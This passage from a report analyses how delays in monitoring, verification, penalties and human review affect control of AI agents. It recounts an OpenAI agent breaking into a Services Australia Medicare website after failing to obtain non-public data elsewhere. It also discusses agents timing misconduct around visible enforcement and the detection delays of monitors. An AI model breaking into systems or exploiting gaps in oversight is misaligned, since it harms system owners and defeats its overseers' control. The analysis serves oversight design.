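One threat can deter cheating in every week of a batch, so longer batches waste less on honest operators. But the penalty soon becomes unrealistic. With four-week batches, the operator must stand to lose 2,500 weeks of honest earnings, or about 48 years' worth. The company also has to keep the results secret until the batch ends. If the operator learns that the first result was good, it knows that no penalty can follow, so it can cheat for the rest of the batch.

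Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, show that results don't have to arrive in batches for this benefit to appear. They study a firm that sells to a series of customers, none of whom can see how much effort it puts in. News about the quality of each product becomes public after a random lag, and the firm doesn't see it any earlier. For a sufficiently patient firm, the best payoff that an equilibrium can sustain is

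1 − [1 ÷ (1 + E)] × [G ÷ (q/p − 1)],

where G is the gain from low effort, p and q are the chances of bad quality with high and low effort, and E is the expected discounted wait until any news arrives. With the operator's numbers, the loss is 0.25 if there is no lag. If the firm values the future almost as much as the present, a fixed lag of one period cuts the loss to about 0.125. A lag that is equally likely to be zero or two periods has the same average but leaves a loss of about 0.143. A predictable lag is therefore better than an erratic one.

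These results concern deterrence. An operator that cheats anyway, or an agent that makes an honest mistake, can keep causing harm until the batch is released.

### Which conduct the penalty answers

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the penalties in the models respond to different things. In Itkin's model, an agent that breaks the rules while the alarm is low may never be penalized, because the crackdown comes later and falls on whoever is breaking the rules then. In the repeated games, dated news lets the other players respond to what a particular player did, even if they learn about it late.

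Suppose the institution in Itkin's model keeps dated records and eventually penalises each act with a probability that depends on how common rule-breaking was when the act took place. An agent that foresees this will base its choice on p(x(t)) instead of p(x(t − Δ)). The delay then disappears from the equation, and Itkin proves that the version without delay is stable.

The wait then matters only if agents give less weight to later penalties, in which case it weakens deterrence but doesn't cause oscillation. If a penalty loses 5% of its weight for each week of delay, a ten-week wait raises the steady share of rule-breakers in Itkin's example from 63% to 71%. With a 24-week wait, breaking the rules is the better choice no matter how common it becomes.

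This depends on agents looking ahead. Agents that change their behaviour only after penalties reach them are still responding to old conditions, and dated records don't remove the delay. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues' population responds this way, and it becomes unstable if all the consequences arrive after the same, sufficiently long delay. For AI agents, the difference might be between a model that can read the penalty rule and plan around it and one that changes only when its developer trains it on past outcomes. No experiment described here compares the two.

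The position of the delay matters in other population models too. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, the balance between strategies oscillates under a long delay when players imitate others based on old payoffs, but it is stable at any delay when new players are instead the offspring of parents who played in the past.

Agents' knowledge of current enforcement also matters. Itkin's reactive agents can time their misconduct because they see the alarm. The company could give agents less to exploit by publishing its penalties but keeping the current number of audits secret, though agents might still work out the number from how often they are penalized.

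Using accumulated history can help the institution too. As with the running average in the simple correction loop, Ben-Khalifa and colleagues find that exponentially distributed delays never destabilise their population, whatever the average delay. But the response to history doesn't have to be gradual. The batch rule imposes no penalty when results are mixed and a huge one when all of them are bad. It can still sustain cooperation because the operator knows the rule in advance and can't see the results as they come in.

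### Late verdicts and late penalties for people

Experiments with people also suggest that the timing of a verdict and the timing of a penalty should be considered together. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020) asked 296 people to guess hidden cards for money. Players could cheat up to four times by looking at the card, each time with a 25% chance of a fine and a one-round suspension.

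| When players learned the verdict | When the penalty came | Share of opportunities in which players cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% |
| Same round | 3 rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that dread of an unknown verdict makes the slowest version effective. But the total time to the penalty could also explain the cheating rates, which were higher at three rounds than at one or five. No group received a prompt verdict and a penalty five rounds later, so the experiment can't separate dread from the length of the wait. The difference in cheating between the slowest version and the one with a late verdict followed promptly by a penalty was also only marginally significant.

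*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* found no such dip in a field experiment where authorities randomly assigned speeding tickets to fast or slow processing. Receiving a ticket strongly and persistently reduced speeding, but the delay did not robustly change the size of the effect. Drivers were 7 to 9% less likely to pay on time when the ticket went out at least four weeks late. Fast tickets still had a large practical advantage, because a driver who slows down only after receiving a ticket keeps speeding until it arrives.

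## Monitoring latency and late correction by AI verifiers

An AI agent can keep doing harm until somebody notices and stops it. Monitoring latency, the time from an agent's action to a monitor's verdict on it, is the first part of that delay. A person or program then has to decide what to do, and that decision does not take effect immediately.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a government minister released in November. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

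| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI said it did not notify the government sooner because it did not know about the breach. The company found it in August, while reviewing past cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. That explains the first 54 days of the delay, but not the 29 days between the internal record and the email. Services Australia checked its inbox for security tips once a day, and constant checking would have shortened the 88-day delay by only a day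 and a half.

A quicker response might not have prevented the break-in, which happened at around 4 or 5 in the morning. To prevent it, a monitor would have had to catch it as it happened. But the vulnerability was still there in September, so other attackers could have used it in the meantime. The government also learned late that the agent might have reached three other systems. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

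### What each hour of delay costs

Some harm is complete as soon as the agent acts, and a later response can only help repair it. Other harm accumulates until the response takes effect. If a software update adds 20 wrong actions per 1,000, the refund fleet makes 12 extra wrong actions an hour. Over the twelve-hour delay from the earlier example, that adds up to 144, and shortening the delay by an hour prevents 12 of them.

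If the harm grows exponentially, the total is

h × (e^(aτ) − 1) ÷ a,

where h is the number of wrong actions per hour at the start, a is the growth rate and τ is the whole delay. The table compares the steady fault with one that starts at a single wrong action an hour and doubles every two hours.

| Delay | Total from the steady fault | Total from the growing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 | 3 |
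| 4 hours | 48 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 96 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 144 | 182 |

Over 12 hours, the growing fault does half of its harm in the last two. Cutting the delay from 12 hours to 10 therefore prevents about 92 wrong actions, compared with 24 for the steady fault.

When a fault's harm grows over time, unpredictable delays also do more damage than fixed delays of the same average length. If the delay is always eight hours, the growing fault causes 43 wrong actions. If it is four hours half the time and twelve hours otherwise, the average delay is still eight hours, but the fault causes an average of 95 wrong actions. The steady fault causes the same average harm in both cases. A company facing faults that spread should therefore look at its longest delays as well as the average.

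### Why monitors wait for evidence

The company could detect faults sooner by raising an alarm at the first suspicious action, but it would get many false alarms. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Observations follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and a monitor has to detect the change quickly without raising too many alarms beforehand. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the usual measure of false alarms as the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed.

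The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running score of the evidence that something has gone wrong:

score(next) = max(0, score(now) + ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)).

Here p₁ is the probability of the latest observation if the agent has gone wrong, and p₀ is its probability if the agent is working normally. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Normal actions lower the score on average, but it cannot fall below zero, so a long good record cannot hide a new fault. After the agent goes wrong, each action raises the score by an average of D, the information per action, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

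If γ is the average number of actions between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is about

ln(γ) ÷ D.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that he proved this limit in 1971 and showed that CUSUM comes close to it. With one false alarm per 10,000 actions and 0.1 nats per action, the formula gives a delay of about 92 actions, or nine minutes for the refund fleet. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 23 actions, while halving the information per action doubles the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) plots the trade-off between false alarms and delay for a simulated signal and finds the slope that the formula predicts.

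The formula is exact only in the limit, as false alarms become extremely rare. A finer approximation treats the evidence as arriving continuously and uses the alarm threshold, H:

γ ≈ (e^H − H − 1) ÷ D and delay ≈ (H − 1 + e^(−H)) ÷ D.

For the same example, it gives about 59 actions instead of 92.

Each action can give the monitor very little information. Suppose the monitor only marks each refund as right or wrong, and the error rate rises from 50 to 70 per 1,000. Errors were already common and become only slightly more so, so each mark provides about 0.0038 nats. If the company accepts one false alarm per million actions, or about one every ten weeks, the finer approximation gives a delay of 1,900 actions, which is just over three hours even if the monitor marks each action instantly. A monitor that got 0.1 nats from each action would need about 11 minutes, so better evidence would shorten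 the delay here far more than a faster computer would.

How long the monitor should wait depends on what errors cost. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, f the chance that a fault starts at any given action, and w the harm per action during a fault. If harm accumulates steadily, the average cost per action is roughly

C ÷ γ + f × w × ln(γ) ÷ D,

which is lowest when γ = CD ÷ (fw). Suppose a false alarm costs as much as ten harmful actions, a fault starts once in 100,000 actions, and every action during a fault is harmful. With 0.1 nats per action, the best interval between false alarms is 100,000 actions. If false alarms cost ten times as much, the interval should be ten times longer, which again adds only 23 actions to the delay.

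These calculations assume that the company knows what both normal and faulty behaviour look like. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it "extremely oversimplified" to assume one known pattern before the change and one after it. An agent may go wrong in a way nobody has seen before, and its normal behaviour may change with each new task. The false-alarm measure also suits a monitor that runs indefinitely, but for a task of fixed length, a company may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that the minimum delay then grows with the logarithm of the task's length.

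Real monitors can also take much longer than the theoretical minimum delay. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested monitors that read a language model's answer as it appears and detect when the model starts making things up. The monitors received 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). Itkin estimated that these carried 3.5 nats of information per token, so the shortest possible delay would be 1.3 tokens at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best monitors caught fewer than a third of the false passages, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on those they caught. Counting the missed passages too, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

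The average false passage was about 11 tokens long, so even a successful alarm tended to come around the time the passage ended. The false-alarm rate was also high for practical use, since an accurate answer of typical length, about 120 tokens, would set off about one false alarm on average. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the monitors' scores, which captured only about a fifth of the estimated information. But the estimate assumes that the 33 measurements vary independently and follow bell curves, and Itkin found that this describes them poorly. The true limit could therefore differ from 1.3 tokens.

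### Late verification among AI agents

A verifier's verdict may also arrive after agents have passed a false claim to one another. In Itkin's model of delayed verification, each agent's belief about a claim is a number, and the agent's error is the distance between that number and the truth. Some agents have the evidence and always hold the true belief. In each round, the others move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and a verifier pushes them towards the truth based on their errors from δ rounds earlier. Faulty agents may add a constant pull away from the truth.

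The errors across the network can be split into independent patterns, such as one in which all the agents are wrong in the same direction. Apart from the constant pull, each pattern follows

x(next) = a × x(now) − β × x(δ rounds ago),

where β is the strength of the correction. The number a is the share of the error that would survive a round without the verifier. It is below 1 because the influence of the informed agents spreads through the network. At a = 1, the equation is the refund reviewer's recurrence, with the threshold in rounds given earlier. The loop is stable only if β is below the limit in the table, which is rounded to two decimal places.

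| Age of the verifier's information | All of the error survives each round (a = 1) | Half of the error survives each round (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 | 1 |
| 2 rounds | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 3 rounds | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 5 rounds | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Very long | close to 0 | close to 0.50 |

The safe correction strength falls as delay grows because the verifier makes more corrections before it sees the effect of the first. But if the error would fade even without the verifier, a correction weaker than 1 − a is safe at any delay. The error pattern that fades most slowly sets the limit for the whole network. Itkin proves that adding informed agents never lowers this limit, provided that agents don't move too far towards their neighbours in each round. If verification is slow, giving more agents the evidence may therefore be safer than strengthening the verifier.

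Messages between agents can also be late. If they are as late as the verifier's corrections, the agents' pull towards each other counts towards the same limit. Stability doesn't depend on the total delay alone. In one of Itkin's examples, the loop is stable when messages and corrections are each one round late, but unstable at the same strengths when messages are immediate and corrections are two rounds late.

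### Tests with language models

These results are proved for the equations, so Itkin also tested loops containing language models. In the first test, three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions over 22 rounds. A program with the correct answers suggested that each agent move its estimate by half its error, measured either in the current round or five rounds earlier. Itkin prompted the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge.

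Itkin counted an overshoot when the agents' average estimate was clearly too high at one point in a run and clearly too low at another. With immediate suggestions, overshoots occurred in 0 to 4% of runs, depending on the model. With suggestions based on estimates five rounds old, they occurred in 96 to 100% of runs for five models and 58% for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo-12B. Estimates also varied more over time with the longer delay, and for five of the six models this held on all eight questions. The original records labelled both delays one round too long, which Itkin corrected in a September 2026 revision.

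Simple arithmetic predicts most of this. An agent that follows immediate suggestions halves its error in each round and never overshoots. With the longer delay, the program repeats its first suggestion six times before its input reflects the first correction. An agent that starts 10 too high and follows each suggestion exactly therefore moves down by 5 six times and ends up 20 too low. The test shows that language models can carry out delayed corrections and swing as a result, but not that ordinary fact-checking produces such corrections, because the program set their size and timing.

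In September 2026, Itkin ran a larger study with ordinary factual questions, 200 each from the public sets PsiloQA and TruthfulQA. Three agents discussed each question for 48 rounds with four peers that always gave wrong answers. A verifier, another copy of the same model, read a short piece of evidence and commented on the agents' answers, either immediately or five rounds late. The study measured how much the share of wrong agents varied over the last 24 rounds.

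The study did not establish whether delay increased or reduced this variation. Agents declined to answer about 27% of the time on PsiloQA and 12% on TruthfulQA, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. Itkin therefore calculated the smallest and largest possible effects by replacing the refusals with right and wrong answers in every possible combination. The effect of delay on the standard deviation could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to +0.13 on TruthfulQA. These ranges are wide, since the standard deviation of a share can't exceed 0.5.

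A second analysis counted refusals separately. The share of answers marked wrong varied slightly more with the delay, by 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Agents refused 1.2 percentage points less often on TruthfulQA when verification was late, though fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more correct answers. Itkin chose this analysis after seeing earlier results.

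The model predicts instability only above a certain correction strength, and the first test used a preset strength. Nobody knows how strongly the agents in the factual study responded to the verifier. If they made only a quarter of the suggested change, the model would predict stability at a delay of five rounds. The lack of a clear effect in that study therefore doesn't refute the model, but there is also no evidence yet that the model describes ordinary verification.

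The type of answer may also matter, because a numerical estimate can overshoot the truth, while a factual answer can only be right or wrong. Factual answers can still swing between the two if peers who are wrong keep influencing the agents. For example, a verifier reading old, correct answers might stay silent while the agents are being persuaded again, then object after they have recovered. Itkin gives a simple equation that produces this kind of cycle, but doesn't show that the agents in the study followed it.

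A company could measure the missing correction strength by running the same tasks with the verifier on and off and recording how far agents move after each comment. Itkin's larger study had no condition without a verifier.

### Corrections that disrupt good work

Even a prompt and accurate warning can make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict while an agent is working whether it will fail. Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to what the agent read. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

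On a set of questions that require several pieces of information, these interventions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to about 38% at best. They lowered the success rate of another agent, GLM-4.7, by 0 to 4 percentage points. On a simulated household task that agents usually failed, the best intervention raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The difference depends on how many failures the intervention rescues and how many successes it spoils. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

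p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so intervention helps only if p > d ÷ (r + d). In a trial of 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small gain, which the full test confirmed.

The refund fleet is at the other extreme. If 7% of its actions are wrong, an intervention has to correct failures at more than 13 times the rate at which it spoils successes. This threshold assumes that every failure is equally bad. If preventing one wrong refund is worth spoiling ten correct ones, the required ratio falls to 1.3. Vasudev and colleagues measured only whether agents completed their tasks, so their results don't rule out interventions that reduce success but prevent serious harm.

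A more accurate critic would bring only limited gains. When Vasudev and colleagues intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed, which requires perfect prediction, success on the question set rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. But that method delays judgement until both runs have finished, so it suits work that has no outside effects until someone accepts the result. It would not suit an agent that pays refunds, because both runs could issue a payment before the results were compared.

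Early interventions were especially harmful. On the question set, whenever a success became a failure, the system had intervened in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. After one rollback, agents sometimes abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which set off further interventions. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% with the critic at its standard setting, and 53% when the system could intervene only after the fifth step.

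Waiting may therefore reduce disruption, as in sequential detection, where a few more observations prevent many false alarms. But the evidence is weak. The difference between 51% and 53% is small for 100 questions, and a system that waits may do less damage simply because it intervenes less often.

### Slow models and fast controllers

An AI verifier also needs time to run. In their September 2026 survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan treat a language model's response time as an ordinary delay in a control loop, and a failed call to the model as a lost message, after which the previous setting stays in force. A setting also stays in force until the next answer arrives. If the model takes 10 seconds and starts again as soon as it finishes, the setting in force is based on information 10 to 20 seconds old.

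Du and Chan recommend that a fast, conventional controller keep the system stable while the language model acts as a slow supervisor, changing the controller's targets and limits. A safety filter checks each change before it takes effect. If the fast controller can withstand small disturbances and the model's mistakes are usually small, the whole system should stay within bounds. Those bounds are wider when the mistakes are larger or the model's answers are further apart. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and they regard the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's main open problem.

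The refund company could copy this design by having a simple program block any refund above a threshold while a slower AI verifier adjusts the threshold. Like a cap on the number of actions, the program would limit the harm done while the verifier is working. But refunds don't follow known physical laws, so the company couldn't prove the program safe as engineers can for some machines. The verifier would also still be adjusting the threshold after a delay, so the threshold could oscillate if the adjustments were too large.

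## Human review as a queue

When an agent asks a person for a decision, the review delay is the time the request waits behind others plus the time the review itself takes. The wait depends on how busy the reviewer is, so a company can't measure its review delay once and treat it as fixed.

### How delay grows with load

Suppose the refund agents send any refund they are unsure about to one reviewer, who can handle ten an hour. If requests arrive at random, then

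average review delay = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates per hour. To see why, let L be the average number of requests that a new one finds ahead of it, counting the one under review. Each of them takes 1/capacity hours, and so does the new request, so the average delay W is (L + 1) ÷ capacity. L also equals arrivals × W, because requests that stay twice as long are present in twice the numbers. Substituting this for L gives the formula.

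| Requests per hour | Average number in the queue or under review | Average delay | Delay that one request in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 4 | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 9 | 9 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 hours | 30 hours |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of each other and of the length of the queue, that their average rate stays constant for a long time, and that the reviewer works whenever a request is waiting. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at nine requests an hour would be 33 minutes instead of an hour. If requests came in bursts, for instance because one software update led many agents to request review at once, the average delay would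 be longer than an hour.

Near full capacity, small changes in the agents' behaviour have large effects on the delay. The fleet takes 600 actions an hour, so nine requests an hour means that agents request review of 1.5% of their actions. If that share rises to 1.6%, the average delay rises from one hour to two and a half. At 1.7%, requests exceed capacity and the queue grows for as long as the rate stays that high.

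A surge can also lengthen delays long after it ends. If requests jump to 15 an hour for four hours, the backlog grows by about 20. When they fall back to nine an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one request an hour, so the reviewer needs about 20 working hours to clear the extra cases.

False alarms also take up the reviewer's capacity. Suppose she gets eight ordinary requests an hour and also checks every alarm from a monitor that reads all 600 actions an hour. With one false alarm per 600 actions, she has nine cases an hour and the average delay is an hour. A more sensitive monitor, with one false alarm per 400 actions, raises the average delay to two hours. By the detection formula in the previous section, with 0.1 nats of information per action, the more sensitive monitor detects a real fault only about 24 seconds sooner.

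Spare capacity also limits how strongly an overseer can correct. If review delay is the only delay in the simple correction loop, the π/2 threshold means the gain must stay below about 1.57 times the spare capacity, so halving the spare capacity halves the strongest safe correction. This is a rough guide because the threshold applies to a constant delay. If the company responds to errors by requiring sign-off for more actions, the correction can also lengthen its own delay by sending more requests to the same reviewer.

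Exponentially weighted averages kept the simple loop stable at any gain, but a queue with exponentially distributed delays, like this one, doesn't guarantee that. Its requests wait behind the same backlog, so when the backlog is long, all the answers are late at once.

### Blocking and after-the-fact review

In blocking review, the agent waits for the answer before it acts. This limits the length of the queue, because a waiting agent can't send another request. Suppose 50 agents each work for an hour, on average, before they need an answer, and one reviewer handles ten requests an hour. Each agent then gets an answer about every five hours and spends four of them waiting. With 25 agents, the wait would fall to an hour and a half, but the fleet would still do ten agent-hours of work per hour, because the reviewer would still handle only ten requests an hour.

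In after-the-fact review, the agent keeps working while the reviewer checks what it has already done. The agent loses no time waiting, but nothing slows it down when the reviewer falls behind. Unreviewed work can build on a mistake, and the company may have to discard all of it.

Which is cheaper depends on how often reviewers object and how much harm a wrong action does. Let W be the delay in hours, q the chance that the reviewer objects, and H the harm from a wrong action, measured in hours of agent work. Blocking costs W hours per request. After-the-fact review costs q × (W + H) on average, if an objection means discarding everything the agent has done since. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

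H > W × (1 − q) ÷ q.

If reviewers object to 7% of actions and take an hour to answer, blocking is worthwhile for actions whose harm exceeds about 13 hours of agent work. At a two-hour delay, the threshold is 27 hours. A longer queue makes blocking harder to justify if the harm is fixed. If a fault spreads, the harm also grows with the delay and can grow faster than the threshold. The thresholds are lower if agents can switch to other tasks while they wait.

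The refund company could use blocking review for large refunds and after-the-fact review for small ones. Both would still take up the same reviewer's limited time.

### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the AI company worked six hours for every hour employees did. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that agents had overtaken employees only in March, and that they spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. An agent therefore waited about four minutes for every minute it worked, the same ratio as in the 50-agent example.

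According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, agent hours cover only sessions that employees started themselves. They add up the time of subagents, helpers that an agent starts and can run in parallel, and leave out waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are the number of staff times 40 hours a week. If the 80% figure also leaves out the longer waits, agents spent even more of their time idle.

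The 80% also includes waiting that isn't queueing for review. An agent may be waiting for its next instruction, or its user may be in a meeting or asleep. The published figures don't separate these causes, so they show that people limit how fast the agents can work, but they don't show how long a request for approval takes.

They also don't show that the waiting is a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents cost little and engineers' time costs a lot, a company may reasonably let the agents wait.

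Reviewing everything would be impossible for some teams. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results as 12 hours for marketing and communications, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, and checking code usually takes longer than reading it.

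Some employees have responded by building tools that sort and monitor agents' requests. In a sample of 2,000 chat summaries labeled by an automatic classifier, the share devoted to managing agents instead of doing the work rose from 10% to 22%. Sorting can help a great deal if it identifies the urgent requests. Suppose one of the refund reviewer's 9.5 requests an hour is urgent and she always takes it next. The average delay for urgent requests falls from two hours to about 12 minutes, while the others take about 13 minutes longer.

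This works only if agents can tell what is urgent. One engineer in the study compared them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much alarm as a bleeding finger. If every agent marks its request as urgent, the average delay goes back to two hours.

### What happened when reviewers fell behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when review work grows faster than the number of reviewers. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company was close to the target after ten months.

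By then, total pull requests were 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. In the simple queue, doubling the load from 4.5 to 9 requests an hour raises the average delay from 11 minutes to an hour. A reviewer who was already busy more than half the time could not keep up with twice the load.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
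|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without any comment.

He and colleagues also measured the time from a developer's first saved change to the final decision. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025. This figure fell in early 2026 because more pull requests were merged without written comments from a person, not because human review became faster. Among pull requests that did receive such comments, the figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. These times include writing the code, so they overstate the review delay.

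The comparison of developers before and after they adopted AI has a control group, but the review trends come from one company over time, so other changes at the company could have contributed to them.

### Can a review queue oscillate?

A backlog can lead reviewers to check less carefully, which lets more errors through. When the errors surface, the company may demand stricter review, which makes the backlog grow again.

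A small model shows when such a cycle would fade. Let b be the backlog compared with its usual level, and let x be the number of requests per week that the company sends for careful review beyond what its reviewers can handle. A negative x means that the company sends fewer than they could handle. The backlog grows at rate x. Suppose a manager lowers x each week by a quarter of the excess backlog. When errors from lax review surface, τ weeks later, she raises x again by a fifth of the earlier shortfall. Then

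b′(t) = x(t),

x′(t) = −0.25 b(t) − 0.2 x(t − τ).

If she responded only to the backlog, it would swing forever in cycles of 12.6 weeks. She would keep relaxing review until the backlog was back to normal, and at that moment review would be at its laxest. Prompt news of errors damps the swing because it makes her restore careful review before the backlog has fallen too far. A longer delay in the news weakens this damping and eventually reverses it. The method used earlier for the pendulum gives a limit of 2.6 weeks for the delay, so the swings grow if errors take four weeks to surface.

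The numbers in this model are invented, and nobody appears to have observed the full cycle in the review of AI agents' work. A study by He and colleagues found only one part of it, that rising load led to less human review. In that study, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Wilmers and colleagues found no difference in deletion or reversal rates between code by agents and code by people when they compared changes by the same person in the same month and the same part of the codebase.

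The AI reviewers may have caught the missing errors, human comments may have prevented few errors to begin with, or the errors may not have surfaced by April 2026. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have moved permanently to automated review, in which case strict human review would not return and there would be no cycle.

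### Counting corrections already under way

In the beer distribution game, a management exercise from the 1960s, delay reliably produces swings. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player orders beer from the next one up the chain, and delivery typically takes two weeks. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill. They can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small change in customer demand usually grows into large swings at the factory, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

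John Sterman used the game in 1989 to study how people handle delayed feedback. One common mistake is to ignore beer that is already on order. Suppose a player is 8 crates short and orders 8 extra. A week later the shelf looks the same, so the player orders 8 more. Both deliveries arrive, and the player has 8 crates too many. The refund reviewer with day-old figures made the same mistake.

A manager with a review backlog can hire too many people if she overlooks the delay before new reviewers are trained. While two new reviewers are still in training, the backlog hasn't fallen yet, so she may hire two more. She can avoid this by allowing for the changes already under way, as the Smith predictor does.

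In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language model agents play the game, one in each role, and compared their results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. When the agents shared no information, many older models had costs about ten times those of the student teams. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The best arrangement used a small reasoning model, Qwen-3 4B, with better prompts, shared data and limits on orders. Its average cost over 30 games was up to 80% below the students'.

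The agents performed well on average but were unreliable. When Long and colleagues repeated a game with identical customer demand, the agents' orders differed from run to run. The differences grew towards the factory end of the chain and over the weeks of the game, because an early difference changed the stock and deliveries that later decisions depended on. Further training that rewarded the performance of the whole chain reduced the extreme orders, as did fixed limits, such as a budget that no order could exceed. By analogy, a company that lets an AI agent manage its review queue could cap how far the agent may change the review rules at once, though the experiment used a beer supply chain and did not test oversight.

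Language models may be less useful for predicting how human reviewers would behave. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran nine experiments on business decisions with models instead of people, including a version of the beer game that tests whether sharing stock figures reduces the swings. Across the nine, the models largely reproduced the published effects, but their responses were often less varied and less extreme than people's. A company that simulated its reviewers this way might correctly predict the direction of a change's effect but underestimate the longest delays. Zhang and colleagues did not test models in a reasoning mode.

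### Feedback that reaches the wrong action

Late human judgement can also teach an agent the wrong lesson during training. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained agents to navigate a maze and drive a simulated taxi. A program simulating a human observer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to its goal and −1 for any other move. The program had a 30% chance of responding immediately, a 60% chance of responding one step late, and a 10% chance of responding two steps late.

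When 30% of responses are immediate, 60% are one step late and 10% are two steps late, a learner that credits each response to its latest move is wrong 70% of the time. Suppose it alternates between good and bad moves. A good move scores +1 when the response is immediate or two steps late, but when the response is one step late, it gets the −1 meant for the bad move before it. Good moves therefore average 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, while bad moves average +0.2, so the learner would come to prefer bad moves.

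Arakawa and colleagues found that feedback could make learning worse when the algorithm ignored the delay. Their own method applied each response to all the moves it might refer to, treating delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. It also learned from the task's own rewards, separately from the human feedback, and relied less on that feedback as training went on. The method learned well even though its assumption about the delays was wrong. Spreading feedback over several moves reduces the error but doesn't always remove it, and in the alternating example good moves would still average about −0.07.

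Developers now usually train language models on people's ratings of stored answers. Each rating stays attached to its answer, so a rater can take a week without affecting which answer gets the credit. Long tasks are still difficult because a reviewer who rejects the result of a 200-step task hasn't identified the step that went wrong, however quickly the rejection arrives.

A similar confusion can occur after training. Suppose a company updates its agents on Wednesday, and on Friday a customer complains about a refund from Monday. A reviewer who counts complaints by arrival date will blame the new version. Recording the agent's version and the time of each action prevents this mistake, but the company still learns about the old fault four days late.

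### Keeping review slow on purpose

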